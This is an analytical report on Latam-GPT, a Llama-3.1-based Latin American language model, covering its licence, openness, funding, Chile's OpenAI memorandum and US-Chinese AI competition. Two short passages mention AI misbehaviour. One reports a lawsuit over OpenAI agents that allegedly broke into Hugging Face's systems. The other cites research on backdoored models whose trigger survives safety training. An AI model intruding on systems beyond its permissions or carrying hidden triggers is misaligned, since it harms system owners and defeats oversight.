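Meta published Llama 3.1 under the Llama 3.1 Community License, and the LatamGPT Team passes the same terms on to everyone who uses Latam-GPT. The licence is free and worldwide, and users own the changes they make to the model, but they must accept several conditions.

The Llama license requires anyone who uses Llama to make and distribute another AI model to put "Llama" at the beginning of its name and display the words "Built with Llama". Latam-GPT's official name is therefore Llama-3.1-70B-LatamGPT-SFT-1.0.

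The naming rule also covers models trained on Llama's output. The team trained Wayra, its small text-quality model, to imitate scores from Llama 3.2, which has a similar licence. Wayra's name should therefore arguably start with "Llama" too, though Meta does not appear to have complained.

Companies that had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before Llama 3.1 came out in July 2024 need separate permission from Meta, which can refuse it. This hardly matters in Latin America, where the whole population is about 660 million.

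Meta's acceptable use policy matters more to governments. It prohibits military uses, espionage and the operation of critical infrastructure, as well as illegal uses. A Latin American defence ministry therefore could not use Latam-GPT for military planning without breaking the licence. Meta makes exceptions for governments it chooses. In November 2024 it opened Llama to US national security agencies, and it later added allies in Europe, Asia and the English-speaking world, but it named no Latin American country.

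Meta can terminate the licence of anyone who breaks its terms, and that person must then stop using Llama and delete it. Meta cannot terminate a licence just because it has changed its mind. People who sue Meta for infringing their intellectual property through Llama also lose their licence on the day they file. A partner newspaper that gave its archive to Latam-GPT and then sued Meta for training Llama on its articles would lose the right to use Latam-GPT. California courts have exclusive jurisdiction over disputes about the licence.

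Meta cannot switch the model off, because the weights can run without an internet connection and send nothing to Meta. If a user refused to delete them, Meta would have to go to court, and it is still unsettled whether copyright protects a model's weights. Hugging Face could take down the download page, but people would keep the copies they already had.

### Improving the model

Meta has more influence over later versions. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and much smaller models have since outperformed it on general tests. The team can keep training it, but a large improvement will probably require a newer base model, and Meta is not obliged to release one.

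Meta has also become more cautious about releasing its models. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, published an essay in favour of open models. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". When Meta published Llama 4 in April 2025, it withheld the licence from people living in the European Union and companies based there. If Meta excluded Latin America from a future release, version 1.0 would be unaffected, but the team could not legally build version 2.0 on the new model.

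The team could switch to a different base model instead. Alibaba, for example, has released many of its Qwen models under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no naming rule or list of banned uses. The team would have to repeat the regional training and the fine-tuning, but it could reuse its text and much of what it learned about learning rates and replay. For a model of the same size, the main training run would again cost about $360,000.

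Brookings warns that an adapted model inherits the original's cultural biases and its tokeniser, which splits words into tokens. A tokeniser built mainly around English may cut a long Quechua word into many pieces, which makes the text slower and more expensive to process. The team can replace the tokeniser, but must then train the model further to use the new one. The team also cannot find out exactly what was in the 15 trillion tokens Meta used for training, because Meta has not published a list.

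### Is the training text public?

The 297-billion-token training corpus was not public when the LatamGPT Team released the model. The model card has only a placeholder where the link should be, and the corpus does not seem to have been released since.

| Item | What the project promised | What it has released |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | An open model of about 70 billion parameters | Yes, at the end of May 2026 |
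| Training text | The whole corpus | Apparently not |
| Data catalogue and technical report | Both "soon" after the weights | Apparently not |
| Training code | Open-source code | Apparently not |
| Test sets | Tests on regional subjects | Partly: 500 Trueque questions are public, and Araujo was able to run CHOCLO |

The promises come from the model card, Florez's slides and a project presentation from December 2025.

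The team has not announced what rights users of the corpus would have. A library's permission to train a model on its collection does not automatically include permission to republish it, and for recent books the library may not own the copyright. Text copied from the web raises the same problem. CENIA may therefore be able to publish only part of the corpus, with a catalogue describing the rest.

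If a Llama model wrote any of the synthetic text in the corpus, Meta's naming rule could also apply to other models trained on that corpus, even ones built on a different base.

### Is Latam-GPT open source?

Latam-GPT is not open source by the definition for AI that the Open Source Initiative published in October 2024. The initiative is a nonprofit whose standard for open-source software is the most widely accepted. Its AI definition requires that people be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose without asking permission. The developer must also release the weights, the code used to train and run the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The data itself can stay private when the developer has no right to share it.

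Latam-GPT meets the requirement on weights and fails the others. CENIA could fix part of this by publishing its code and data catalogue, but any version built on Llama 3.1 would still fail because Meta restricts how Llama can be used and has not released the required information about its training data. The Open Source Initiative has rejected the Llama licence for similar reasons.

Even specialists still call Latam-GPT "open source". Linna (2026) did so in October in *Chile launches open source AI model Latam-GPT*, written for the European Commission's Open Source Observatory. "Open weights" is more accurate, because a university in Bolivia can alter version 1.0 but cannot reproduce the regional training or check which Bolivian texts were used.

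### Staff and money

According to the project's December 2025 presentation, more than 130 people from over 50 institutions work in four groups: data, pre-training, ethics, and alignment and evaluation. Probably only a few of them can run a training job across dozens of servers. A foreign company could hire those few for salaries that CENIA cannot match. The project can't prevent this, but it can limit the damage from each departure by writing down what its engineers learned. The missing technical report and code would also help, since a new team could start from them instead of repeating the failed experiments.

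The cash for version 1.0 came from within the region. Rivero reports a launch budget of about $300,000 from CENIA and $250,000 from CAF, a development bank whose member countries are mostly in Latin America and the Caribbean. These sums are small enough for a few universities or another development bank to replace, but they leave the project dependent on in-kind contributions such as Microsoft's credits, which are worth as much as CAF's share.

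### Sovereignty in name only?

Critics can argue that the region controls only the least expensive parts. Meta did about 98 per cent of the computation behind the weights, Amazon supplied the servers, and Microsoft now pays to keep the model running. Reyes's objection in La Tercera about outside infrastructure is correct.

The project's defenders can reply that cheap parts are not always easy to replace. CENIA could leave Azure in a day and move to a different base model with a few months' work and perhaps half a million dollars. But the team spent about two years persuading dozens of institutions to hand over text and learning how to train on it, and no supplier sells that collection or that expertise.

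This reply rebuts the claim that the project has achieved nothing, but it does not establish autonomy, because CENIA can switch suppliers only while some foreign company keeps publishing good base models. The value of the text is also uncertain, because Latam-GPT beats Llama by only 1.9 points on the project's own CHOCLO test.

The reply also treats CENIA and the region as the same thing. Until the corpus and code are public, a ministry in Lima that wants a new version needs consent from CENIA in Santiago, even if CENIA may be a friendlier supplier than Meta. CENIA could give the rest of the region more control without buying any chips, by publishing the code, the technical report and whatever text it has the right to share. US and Chinese companies could then train on that text too, which would weaken any advantage Latam-GPT has but might improve their models' answers about Latin America.

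## What happened after Boric left office?

Chile's new government also says the country should do more than consume AI, but its most visible step has been an agreement with OpenAI. The government does not appear to have cancelled Latam-GPT, cut its funding or given it new money. No ministry, school system or hospital in Latin America seems to use the model.

Boric left office on 11 March 2026, 29 days after the launch ceremony. His successor was the conservative José Antonio Kast.

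### The policy Kast inherited

*Traspaso de Gobierno 2022-2026*, the outgoing science ministry's handover report, gives three reasons for having an AI policy. One is technological sovereignty, by which the ministry meant building enough scientific and computing capacity to depend less on other countries and to adapt models to local data and language. The other two are protecting people's rights and modernising the state by automating routine work and improving services such as health care and education.

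The report lists Latam-GPT among the strategic projects the ministry worked on with CENIA. It urges the next government to continue the policy so that the skills and institutions built since 2022 are not lost.

Boric's government also wanted public bodies to use AI, and it treated that aim as separate from sovereignty. A later government could therefore modernise public bodies with AI at the expense of sovereignty and still claim, with some justification, to be continuing the policy.

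### Lincolao's priorities

Kast's science minister is Ximena Lincolao, who built her career in the United States and had several dealings with the technology industry there, according to Cooperativa's *Los vínculos previos entre la ministra Lincolao y OpenAI* (2026). In August 2026 her ministry set six priorities for 2026 to 2030 and said it was preparing a new AI bill. *Ministerio de Ciencia fija seis ejes para 2026-2030* (Arriaza, 2026) quotes her as saying that Chile cannot limit itself to consuming AI and that "we also have to create with it".

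This closely resembles the warning from Boric's minister, Aldo Valle, about being a "passive user or recipient". But creating *with* AI is a smaller ambition than creating AI. A startup can build a successful product on ChatGPT without anyone in Chile knowing how to train a model. The word "with" is weak evidence of a policy change, but the agreements Lincolao signed in November are consistent with one.

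Boric's government had already introduced an AI bill in 2024. *Artificial intelligence* (Deslandes, 2026) reports that it was still before Congress in June 2026. Like the European Union's AI Act, the bill sorts AI systems by risk and puts the heaviest duties on the riskiest. It also includes measures for small firms and "sandboxes" in which companies can test new systems more safely. Chile's Transparency Council had warned that "excessive or premature regulation" could harm innovation. It is unclear whether Lincolao's bill will replace the older one or amend it.

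The government ordered a 3 per cent budget cut across the ministries for 2026. Lincolao promised not to cut science funding, according to CNN Chile's *Ministra Lincolao por recorte del 3%*. Neither she nor the finance ministry seems to have announced any decision on CENIA or Latam-GPT. The project therefore has no visible sponsor for its next version apart from Microsoft's cloud credits.

### The agreement with OpenAI

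On 16 November 2026, Lincolao and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed a memorandum of understanding in San Francisco. The Chilean newspaper El Mercurio obtained the three-page text, and GDA, a group of Latin American newspapers, republished the paper's report as *Así es el acuerdo entre OpenAI y el MinCiencia que firmó Lincolao* (2026).

The memorandum aims to improve public services, train civil servants to use AI, look for ways to support the science ministry's own technology, and help Chilean startups. It covers health, education and research as well as the ministry's own work. The two sides will explore using ChatGPT Work, ChatGPT Edu, the programming tool Codex, and products for cybersecurity and health. OpenAI's representatives will meet the ministry every month.

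The memorandum with OpenAI includes no investment, no minimum purchase and no computing infrastructure in Chile. The first stage is free, but public bodies will have to pay for any specific projects they decide to develop, according to El Mostrador's *Ministra Lincolao acuerda con OpenAI capacitar funcionarios* (2026).

El Mercurio describes the agreement as OpenAI's way into the Chilean state, which seems right. Officials who have learned to work with ChatGPT will probably want to keep it when their ministry has to start paying for it, even if a rival is cheaper.

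The agreement is part of OpenAI for Countries, a programme that Lincolao says ten other countries have joined, including South Korea, the United Kingdom and Germany. Cooperativa's *Lincolao firmó acuerdo con CEO de OpenAI* (2026) quotes her as saying that Chile is the first Latin American country "to establish this direct collaboration". OpenAI had signed a letter of intent for a large data centre in Argentina in October 2025, but with a private company, Sur Energy, so her claim appears to hold for agreements with a government.

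El Mostrador counted this as the minister's second AI agreement in a week. The other was evidently with ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices. In CNN Chile's *Chile quiere jugar en las grandes ligas de la innovación global* (2026), Lincolao says the ElevenLabs agreement will give 185 Chilean startups access to the latest technology. That agreement also helps Chileans create with AI that a foreign company controls.

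### Who gets the data?

Most of the dispute is about personal data. Gael Yeomans, a member of Congress who leads Boric's party, the Frente Amplio, accused Lincolao of signing "behind Chile's back" and asked whether OpenAI would have access to Chileans' data. Lincolao answered that there was "no exchange of data". *No hay intercambio de datos* (Constanzo, 2026) reports that she blamed part of the controversy on a "lack of understanding" of how such agreements work.

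El Mercurio found that the memorandum does not specify any use of state or local databases and leaves the terms for data processing and security to "future contracts". Lincolao is therefore right that Chile has not agreed to hand over data, but nobody has yet said how the state would protect it, as Yeomans points out.

Lincolao's own explanation suggests that her assurance is temporary. In CNN Chile's *Tras tensiones en el Ministerio de Ciencia* (2026), she contrasts a memorandum, which only opens space for research, with a purchase tender, which involves handing over data. She has also said that the state would hold a tender before buying anything from OpenAI. Together, these statements mean that a public body could start handing over data once it becomes a paying customer.

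Data could also leak before then. If the free stage gives civil servants access to ChatGPT, one of them could paste a patient's file into it during a training course, with no contract governing what happens to the data. The science ministry's 2024 guidelines on AI in public services call for protecting personal data, but they do not bind OpenAI.

However, some officials are probably already using AI on private accounts. According to TeleSemana, Microsoft estimates that 24 per cent of working-age Chileans used AI in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 18.8 per cent worldwide. Giving officials training and an official account with agreed terms would be safer than leaving them to make their own arrangements.

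The El Mostrador opinion column *Ministra Lincolao, muéstrenos lo que firmó* (2026) objects to signing first and finding out afterwards. It argues that this may work in business, where people risk their own money, but not with personal data, which can't be taken back once shared. This is a good reason to settle the terms before the first contract. It is a weaker objection to a memorandum that involves no purchase, because the state could still decline to buy anything.

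### Did Chile sign too early?

Flavio Salazar, Boric's first science minister (March to September 2022), makes the broadest case against the agreement. In an interview on 24 November, reported in El Ciudadano's *Is Science for Chile or Big Tech?* (2026), he said the minister's signature "essentially threatens, whether intended or not, the sovereignty of the country". He called it premature to sign before Chileans had agreed on the institutions they wanted for AI, and argued that no single person or agency should decide for everyone.

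Some of Salazar's claims are questionable. He said the public had not been told the objectives, although El Mercurio had published them six days earlier. He also said that Chile had not approved its data protection law. Congress had passed a new one in 2024, but it was not due to take effect until 1 December 2026, so a 1999 law still applied when Lincolao signed. He was right that Chile had no AI law, and the memorandum does leave the uses, resources and terms of access to later agreements.

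Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a computer scientist who holds Chile's national prize for applied science, objects to the choice of OpenAI as a partner and asked whether Chile wanted to depend on a company "with so little ethics". Members of Congress also wanted to know why the ministry had picked OpenAI over other companies. On the day of the signing, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over alleged security failures, after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. Hugging Face distributes Latam-GPT's files.

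Lincolao says the purpose is to build a solid strategy for modernising what the state has, according to Puranoticia's *Ministra Lincolao defiende acuerdo con OpenAI* (2026). In a letter to El Mercurio, she denied that Chile would depend on other people's technology. She said the ministry was working with several partners to strengthen Chile's "own capabilities" and wanted whatever they developed in Chile to stay there.

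Eduardo Cretton, a deputy from the right-wing UDI party, said some critics seemed to want the state to remain a "pedal-powered tank". Patricio Cofré, who leads the data and AI practice at the consultancy EY, thinks training civil servants is the most important part, because it could simplify paperwork and improve service. He adds that the work will need clear rules on data and measurable results. The ministry does not seem to have published either so far.

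Salazar's timing argument is much stronger for the contracts than for the memorandum. Congress had spent more than two years on the AI bill, and waiting for it could have delayed even basic training. But the ministry did not have to negotiate in private with one company. It could have published the text, invited several suppliers to offer training, and explained how it would choose between them.

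### The Comptroller's review

El Mostrador's *Acuerdo del Gobierno con OpenAI bajo la lupa* (2026) reports that the agreement also includes confidentiality terms. Jaime Araya, an independent deputy, asked the Comptroller General, the office that checks whether government acts are legal, to examine whether Lincolao had the power to sign the agreement and what rules would govern later purchases. He argued that transparency should come first when a public body deals with a multinational without a prior public procurement process.

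The Comptroller asked the ministry for details. El Ciudadano dates the request to 20 November. 24 Horas' *Contraloría oficia a Lincolao por acuerdo con OpenAI y pide antecedentes* (2026) reports that the document is dated 18 November and gave the ministry ten working days to reply, counted from when officials finished processing it. The deadline therefore probably fell between 2 and 4 December. Chilean media do not appear to have reported a reply or a ruling by 6 December.

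The Comptroller reviews the legality of a policy rather than its merits, so a ruling would settle whether Lincolao acted within her powers but not whether OpenAI is a good partner.

On 19 November, Kast accepted the resignation of the ministry's undersecretary, Carolina Rossi, after weeks of disagreement between her and the minister, Lincolao, over dismissals. Rossi's predecessor had left in May, also after differences with Lincolao. The government's spokesman admitted that the ministry had not worked as hoped, but Lincolao said she felt "absolutely backed" by Kast. This turnover may make it harder for the ministry to negotiate good terms with OpenAI or plan a second version of Latam-GPT.

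### Does any public body use Latam-GPT?

There is no public evidence that one does. At the end of October, CENIA and Microsoft were still planning their case studies in education, public services and health.

Most likely, a few institutions have experimented with Latam-GPT and none relies on it. A hospital could have downloaded the model and tested it without telling anyone, but regular use would be easier to notice because it takes expensive processors and people to build an application around the model. CENIA would also have every reason to publicise a ministry or hospital that had adopted it.

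### Can the two policies coexist?

In principle they can, since CENIA is not trying to compete with ChatGPT and itself works with US companies. The two options also give a ministry different kinds of control.

| | Latam-GPT | OpenAI's services |
|---|---|---|
| What a ministry receives | Model files | Finished tools such as ChatGPT |
| Who runs the model | The ministry, or a host it chooses | OpenAI |
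| Cost | No licence fee, but hardware and staff | Free first stage, then payment for projects |
| Where the data goes | It can stay on the ministry's own computers | Later contracts will set the terms |
| If the supplier withdraws | The ministry keeps its copy | The service stops |

In practice, OpenAI's products and Latam-GPT may compete for the same users. The OpenAI memorandum and CENIA's planned case studies both cover education, health and public services. A school authority that already has ChatGPT Edu has little reason to pay for an application built on Latam-GPT, especially given the model's weak results on general tests. El Mercurio's account of the memorandum mentions no role for CENIA or its model.

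The agreement serves Boric's aim of modernising the state and may give Chileans useful skills, but it works against his aim of depending less on foreign suppliers. His government had not resolved that conflict either, because it launched a model that no public service was ready to use.

If the tenders that Lincolao has promised require a system that a public body can run on its own computers or move to another supplier, CENIA could bid with Latam-GPT or a successor built on a better base model. OpenAI will have little competition if the ministry instead specifies features particular to ChatGPT.

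## Where does Latam-GPT leave Latin America between US and Chinese AI?

Latam-GPT leaves Latin America almost as dependent on foreign AI as before. The governments that have announced large AI projects have mostly turned to US companies, and the strongest free alternatives come from China and Google. Latam-GPT may still improve the region's bargaining position, mainly by training people who can use those free models.

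### How far behind is the region?

Rivero compares Latam-GPT's launch budget of about $550,000 with the billions that US and Chinese companies invest. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon alone planned about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026. At that rate, Amazon spends Latam-GPT's launch budget about every 80 seconds. The comparison is a little unfair because Amazon is building for millions of customers, while CENIA was paying for one model.

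Comparing training runs is fairer. The research group Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations and $490 million to train. That is about 4,000 times the computation of Latam-GPT's regional stage, and nearly 80 times the total if Meta's original training is included. Leading developers rarely publish such figures, but their late-2026 models probably used more computation than Grok 4.

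Chinese models are also much larger than Latam-GPT. *Alibaba presenta su último modelo de IA con capacidades mejoradas de codificación* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, lists 2.4 trillion parameters for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3, an open model from the startup Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 has 40 times as many parameters as Latam-GPT. The difference in computing per token is probably smaller, because models of this size usually have a mixture-of-experts design, which activates only a fraction of the parameters for each token.

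### The region's own computers

The best regional figures come from CENIA's Latin American AI Index (ILIA). The October 2026 edition ranks Chile first of 20 countries, with 71.4 points to Brazil's 68.4 and Uruguay's 67.0. But Brazil has 87.7 per cent of the region's GPUs, the kind of chip used for AI, and 92 per cent of the region's processing capacity, according to Canal-AR's *ILIA 2026* (2026). El Español's *Chile lidera la inteligencia artificial en América Latina* (2026) also gives the 92 per cent figure.

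If both percentages describe the same machines, the average GPU in Brazil is about 1.6 times as powerful as one elsewhere in the region. The previous edition, ILIA (2025), shows a similar imbalance in high-performance computing. Brazil had over 121,000 teraflops (trillions of operations a second), Argentina 8,582 and Mexico 7,235. GPUs per person were spread more evenly, which the index presents as an opportunity for smaller economies such as Uruguay and Costa Rica.

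The region's AI researchers can use less computing power than Brazil's share suggests. Several of Brazil's largest supercomputers belong to the oil company Petrobras, which needs them to process geological surveys, so a university in Peru could not expect to borrow one for a month to train a language model.

The 2026 index also compares the region with Germany, Spain, Estonia, Portugal and Singapore. TeleSemana reported that Germany's capacity was 29 times Brazil's, but Canal-AR says the five countries average about 29 times as many GPUs per million people as the region. Canal-AR is more likely to be right because it specifies what the index compared, while TeleSemana conflates the GPU and processing shares. A small, rich country such as Singapore can also heavily affect a five-country average, so the figure is weak evidence about Germany in particular.

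According to the regional supercomputing network SCALAC, the index shows that computing is one of Latin America's largest gaps, alongside business adoption and the implementation of national strategies. CENIA has an interest in that conclusion because it wants a bigger computer, but the figures support it. Money is also short. About 85 per cent of the countries have a national AI strategy, but only Brazil and Colombia have a budget for theirs. *Chile lidera por cuarto año índice latinoamericano de IA* (Corvalán, 2026) also notes that Chile trails the European and Asian countries in infrastructure, research and adoption. Chile's first place in the index therefore does not mean that it could pay for a competitive model.

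Running finished models is a much smaller problem. Raúl Katz, a telecommunications economist formerly at Columbia University, said at the index's launch that the region had enough infrastructure for the use he expects around the end of the decade. InvestChile, the country's investment agency, counts 166 megawatts of data-centre capacity in Chile, 15 per cent of the regional total (*Chile hosts 15% of all data centers*, 2026). That puts the whole region at about 1,100 megawatts, slightly less than the 1,200 planned for OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas. This is too little to compete in training the largest models but plenty for running smaller ones.

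### Three sources of AI

Latin American institutions can pay for a US service, download a Chinese model, or use a regional model such as Latam-GPT.

| | Paid US services | Downloadable Chinese models | Latam-GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Fee per user or per token | Free files, plus hardware and staff | Free files, plus hardware and staff |
| General ability | Highest | Behind the best US models, but well ahead of Latam-GPT | Weak for its size |
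| What the supplier can do | End the service or raise its price | Stop releasing new versions | CENIA can stop releasing versions; Meta can end the licence of a user who breaks it |
| Where data goes | To the supplier | Nowhere, if the user runs the model | Nowhere, if the user runs the model |

US and European companies also publish downloadable models, which widens Latin America's choice. Google's Gemma 4 31B beat both Latam-GPT and Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B on the Trueque test of regional questions.

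For a small office, the US service is usually cheapest. At $20 per person a month, a common price for a chatbot subscription, a ministry with 1,000 officials would pay $240,000 a year. Renting two H200 chips, enough for one full copy of Latam-GPT, would cost about $70,000 a year at $4 an hour each. With one engineer at $50,000, running Latam-GPT would cost the ministry about as much as 500 subscriptions. Two chips might serve all 1,000 officials if few of them used the model at once, but a national school system would need far more chips.

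A Chinese model can need less hardware than Latam-GPT. In December 2026 Alibaba released Qwen4-35B-A3B, the first open-weight model in its Qwen4 family. According to Europa Press' *Alibaba lanza Qwen4-35B-A3B* (2026), it runs on a single GPU and comes close to OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. The largest Chinese models need far more hardware. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3's weights would fill 20 H200s, which would cost about $700,000 a year to rent, more than Latam-GPT's launch budget.

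Chinese models have tended to do worst on tests of knowledge about the region. Qwen3.6 came last on both CHOCLO and Trueque, and Qwen3 and Kimi-K2-thinking trailed GPT-4.1-mini on LatamQA. Those tests do not cover the newest Chinese models, but anyone building a history tutor for Peruvian schools should check a Chinese model's knowledge of the region before choosing it for its general scores.

The suppliers also have different kinds of power. A US company can end access overnight, and US sanctions can force it to. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in Cuba, for example. A Chinese company can't recall a model that people have already downloaded, but it can keep its next one closed. Alibaba's top model, Qwen4-Max, is closed, according to ABC Color's *Alibaba presenta Qwen4-Max, un modelo de IA que prioriza la ciberdefensa* (2026).

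Data exposure depends more on who runs the model than on who made it. A hospital that runs Qwen on its own computers sends nothing to Alibaba. If its staff use DeepSeek's app, their questions go to servers in China, where the law requires companies to assist the intelligence services. US services carry a similar risk under the CLOUD Act.

### What do people in the region use?

Demand for AI in the region is high. Latin America accounts for 14 per cent of visits to AI tools but only 11 per cent of the world's internet users, according to ECLAC, the UN's economic commission for the region. Microsoft estimates reported by TeleSemana show that 29.7 per cent of working-age people in Costa Rica used AI in the second quarter of 2026, slightly above the 28.8 per cent average for rich countries. The figure was 25.9 per cent in Colombia and 20.2 per cent in Brazil.

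According to ILIA figures reported by Canal-AR, 27.6 per cent of large companies have adopted AI, compared with 12.8 per cent of medium ones and 6.8 per cent of small ones. The figures don't identify which models these companies use, and a company that runs a downloaded model leaves no public record of it.

The clearest evidence about governments is their announcements, which mostly involve US suppliers. In 2024 Brazil's solicitor general's office hired OpenAI, through Microsoft's cloud, to help screen lawsuits against the state. In December 2025 El Salvador and xAI announced a plan to bring Grok to more than a million public-school students over two years. Chile signed its memorandum with OpenAI in November 2026. These cases probably overstate the US share, because companies publicise contracts, while downloads of Qwen by a ministry's technicians go unannounced.

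Cuba is the main exception. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that DeepSeek had about half of the Cuban market. Cubans had little choice, since the main US companies don't serve them. But their case suggests that if the US cut off other countries, people there would turn to a free Chinese chatbot long before anyone finished a public service built on Latam-GPT.

### US and Chinese policy

The US government wants other countries to buy American AI as a package. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports that combine chips, cloud services, models and applications, with help from federal lenders. A package is convenient for a ministry with few engineers, but it also makes switching suppliers harder, because the ministry would have to replace several layers at once.

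China offers credit and cooperation agreements as well as free models. At a summit with Latin American and Caribbean states in Beijing in May 2025, President Xi Jinping offered a credit line of about $9 billion, and the governments agreed on a plan for 2025 to 2027 that includes AI. Boric attended the summit. The credit is for general development, so it is unclear how much will reach AI projects.

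US and Chinese companies are building data centres in the region. Amazon announced in May 2025 that it would invest $4 billion in Chile, and Microsoft opened a group of data centres there the following month. Huawei has offered cloud services from Chile since 2019. In December 2025 TikTok, the Chinese-founded video service, announced a data centre in Brazil costing more than 200 billion reais, about $37 billion. These projects add computing capacity in the region but don't give its governments control of the machines.

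The US has pressed hardest over infrastructure. The White House's December 2025 national security strategy aims to stop rivals from outside the Western Hemisphere from owning or controlling the region's vital assets. Chile felt the effect on 20 February 2026, ten days after the Latam-GPT launch, when the US State Department announced visa restrictions on three Chilean officials over a proposed Chinese submarine cable between Chile and Hong Kong. One of them was the transport and telecommunications minister, Juan Carlos Muñoz.

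No Latin American government appears to have faced similar punishment for using a Chinese language model. Anyone can download a model in an afternoon, without the permit that a fixed cable requires. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could break US export rules, so building a supercomputer with them would be a bigger political risk than using Qwen.

Chile has good reasons to avoid taking sides. China buys nearly 40 per cent of Chile's exports, much of that copper, but Chile's recent AI agreements are with US companies. Ximena Lincolao, the science minister, said at the ILIA launch that the government was also looking at how to enter the semiconductor supply chain, given the country's minerals and mining tradition. Copper and lithium probably give Chile more influence over China or the US than a language model could.

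### Does a regional model give bargaining power?

A buyer bargains better with a good alternative. For a ministry negotiating with OpenAI,

highest acceptable price = value of the service − net value of the best alternative

Suppose a US service would save the ministry $1 million a year. Latam-GPT would save $600,000 but cost $150,000 to run, for a net value of $450,000. A downloaded copy of Qwen would save $850,000 and cost the same to run, for a net value of $700,000. These numbers are invented, but any similar set would show the same pattern.

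| Alternatives available | Highest price the ministry should pay |
|---|---|
| None | $1,000,000 |
| Latam-GPT | $550,000 |
| Qwen | $300,000 |
| Both | $300,000 |

If Latam-GPT were the only alternative to OpenAI, it would nearly halve the price that OpenAI could charge. Once Qwen is also available, Latam-GPT makes no difference, because only the best alternative limits the price. This is the main weakness in the case for Latam-GPT as a bargaining tool. Test results available to OpenAI show that Latam-GPT does worse than Gemma at mathematics, general knowledge and Copuchat users' questions, so OpenAI would not lower its price to compete with Latam-GPT.

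Latam-GPT would matter more for jobs where regional facts are more important than general ability, or if US pressure made Chinese models unusable. Even then, Gemma would remain available unless Google or the US government restricted future versions.

The specialists are more valuable than the model. A ministry can't use the alternative in the table if it can't install Qwen, secure it and connect it to its records. The Latam-GPT project has given people practice in this kind of work that they can apply to any open model.

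Brazil's experience with an AIDS drug shows how this can work. In 2007 the US company Merck charged Brazil $1.59 a pill for efavirenz and offered a 30 per cent discount. The government overrode the patent and imported an Indian version for about 45 cents, and a state laboratory later began making the drug. Brazil's first real alternative was therefore another foreign product, and its own expertise helped reduce its dependence later. Chinese open models could likewise give Latin America a first alternative to US AI. The comparison has limits because Latam-GPT, unlike a generic drug, can't do the same job as the product it would replace, in this case ChatGPT.

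CENIA's partners might also use their text to bargain. AI companies pay for archives, and in 2024 OpenAI signed a deal with Prisa, the Spanish publisher of El País. But the roughly 200 billion tokens that partners supplied to Latam-GPT are little more than 1 per cent of what Meta used for Llama 3.1. CENIA may not have the right to resell the text, and a US company could approach the same libraries and newspapers directly.

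Governments could gain more from AI companies by negotiating together. Brookings finds Latam-GPT remarkable for its institutional coordination rather than its technical design. There is no sign that the 15 participating countries have tried to use that coordination to agree on common terms for data protection, prices and moving to another supplier. If they did, AI companies would have more reason to accept those terms than when Chile or El Salvador negotiates alone.

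So far, the only visible concession to the project is $250,000 in cloud credits from Microsoft, which is some evidence that a regional model attracts offers from large companies. But the credits can only be spent on Azure, so they also tie the project more closely to Microsoft.

### Building the next version on a Chinese model

The team could train its next version on a Chinese base model instead of Llama, and Qwen4-35B-A3B would be an obvious candidate. If its name follows Alibaba's usual convention, it has 35 billion parameters and activates about 3 billion for each token. Training computation depends on the active parameters, so repeating the regional stage would take about one twenty-third as much computation as it did with Llama. At the same price per unit of computation, that would cost about $15,000 instead of $360,000. Chips run mixture-of-experts models less efficiently, so the real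 cost could be several times higher, but it would still be easily affordable.

The new version would probably be much better at mathematics and general questions. It would also fit on one H200 without compression, so more universities could run it. It is less certain that it would be better on questions about Latin America. If larger models store more facts, a model with half of Latam-GPT's parameters might lose some of the local detail that the project exists to provide. But Qwen models start out weaker than Llama on questions about the region, so training on the project's text could improve them more.

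The team would again need to keep the model from forgetting what it had already learned, especially if it used a smaller model. It would also need to check whether Alibaba has published a version from before instruction tuning. If not, the regional training could damage the tuning that makes the model useful.

A Chinese base model would end the dependence on Meta's licence, provided that Alibaba releases it under the Apache 2.0 terms it used for many earlier Qwen models. It would also bring Chinese censorship into a model meant to represent Latin America. For instance, a pupil in Paraguay, which recognises Taiwan, might ask about the island and get Beijing's answer. In 2025 a US government evaluation found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as the US models it tested. The evaluators work for a rival government, but Chinese law does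 require AI services to follow the Communist Party's line. Developers can reduce the problem with further training, as the US company Perplexity did with a DeepSeek model in 2025.

Hidden flaws are harder to rule out. Researchers at Anthropic showed in 2024 that a model trained to misbehave when it sees a certain trigger can keep doing so after safety training. Nobody has shown that Qwen has such a trigger, and an American base model could have one too. But a Chilean ministry that wanted to stay on good terms with Washington might refuse to use a Qwen-based Latam-GPT even without such evidence.

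Gemma 4 avoids most of these political problems. Google also publishes it under Apache 2.0, and the 31-billion-parameter version did better than Qwen3.6 on both of the project's regional tests. Choosing it would keep the project on a US base model, but with a less restrictive license than Meta's.

CENIA could choose between Gemma and Qwen by training both on the same 10 billion tokens of regional text and comparing the results, rather than by country of origin. At the price of the first run, the trial would cost about $5,000 for Gemma and less for Qwen. The Microsoft credits could cover both before they expire in February 2027.

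## How does it compare with other national and regional models?

Latam-GPT cost far less than most comparable projects, but it has published less of its work than the Swiss and Singaporean ones and has fewer known users. A Basque team gained much more than CENIA from adapting Llama 3.1 70B, mainly because Llama was so poor at Basque to begin with.

The table shows the projects' status in late 2026, except where a cell gives an earlier date. MIT and Apache 2.0 are standard open-source licences.

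| Project | Starting point | Largest size (parameters) | Training text | Licence | Owner of the computers | Budget | Test results | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latam-GPT | Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | Not released | Meta's | Amazon | $550,000 at launch | 1.9 points above Llama on CHOCLO, 10 below in mathematics | Trials and company plans |
| Apertus, Switzerland | From scratch | 70 billion | Open | Apache 2.0, plus a use policy | Swiss public centre | Over 10 million chip-hours, shared with other models | Behind similar open-weight models in mathematics and programming | At least 70 deployments, one in a cantonal government |
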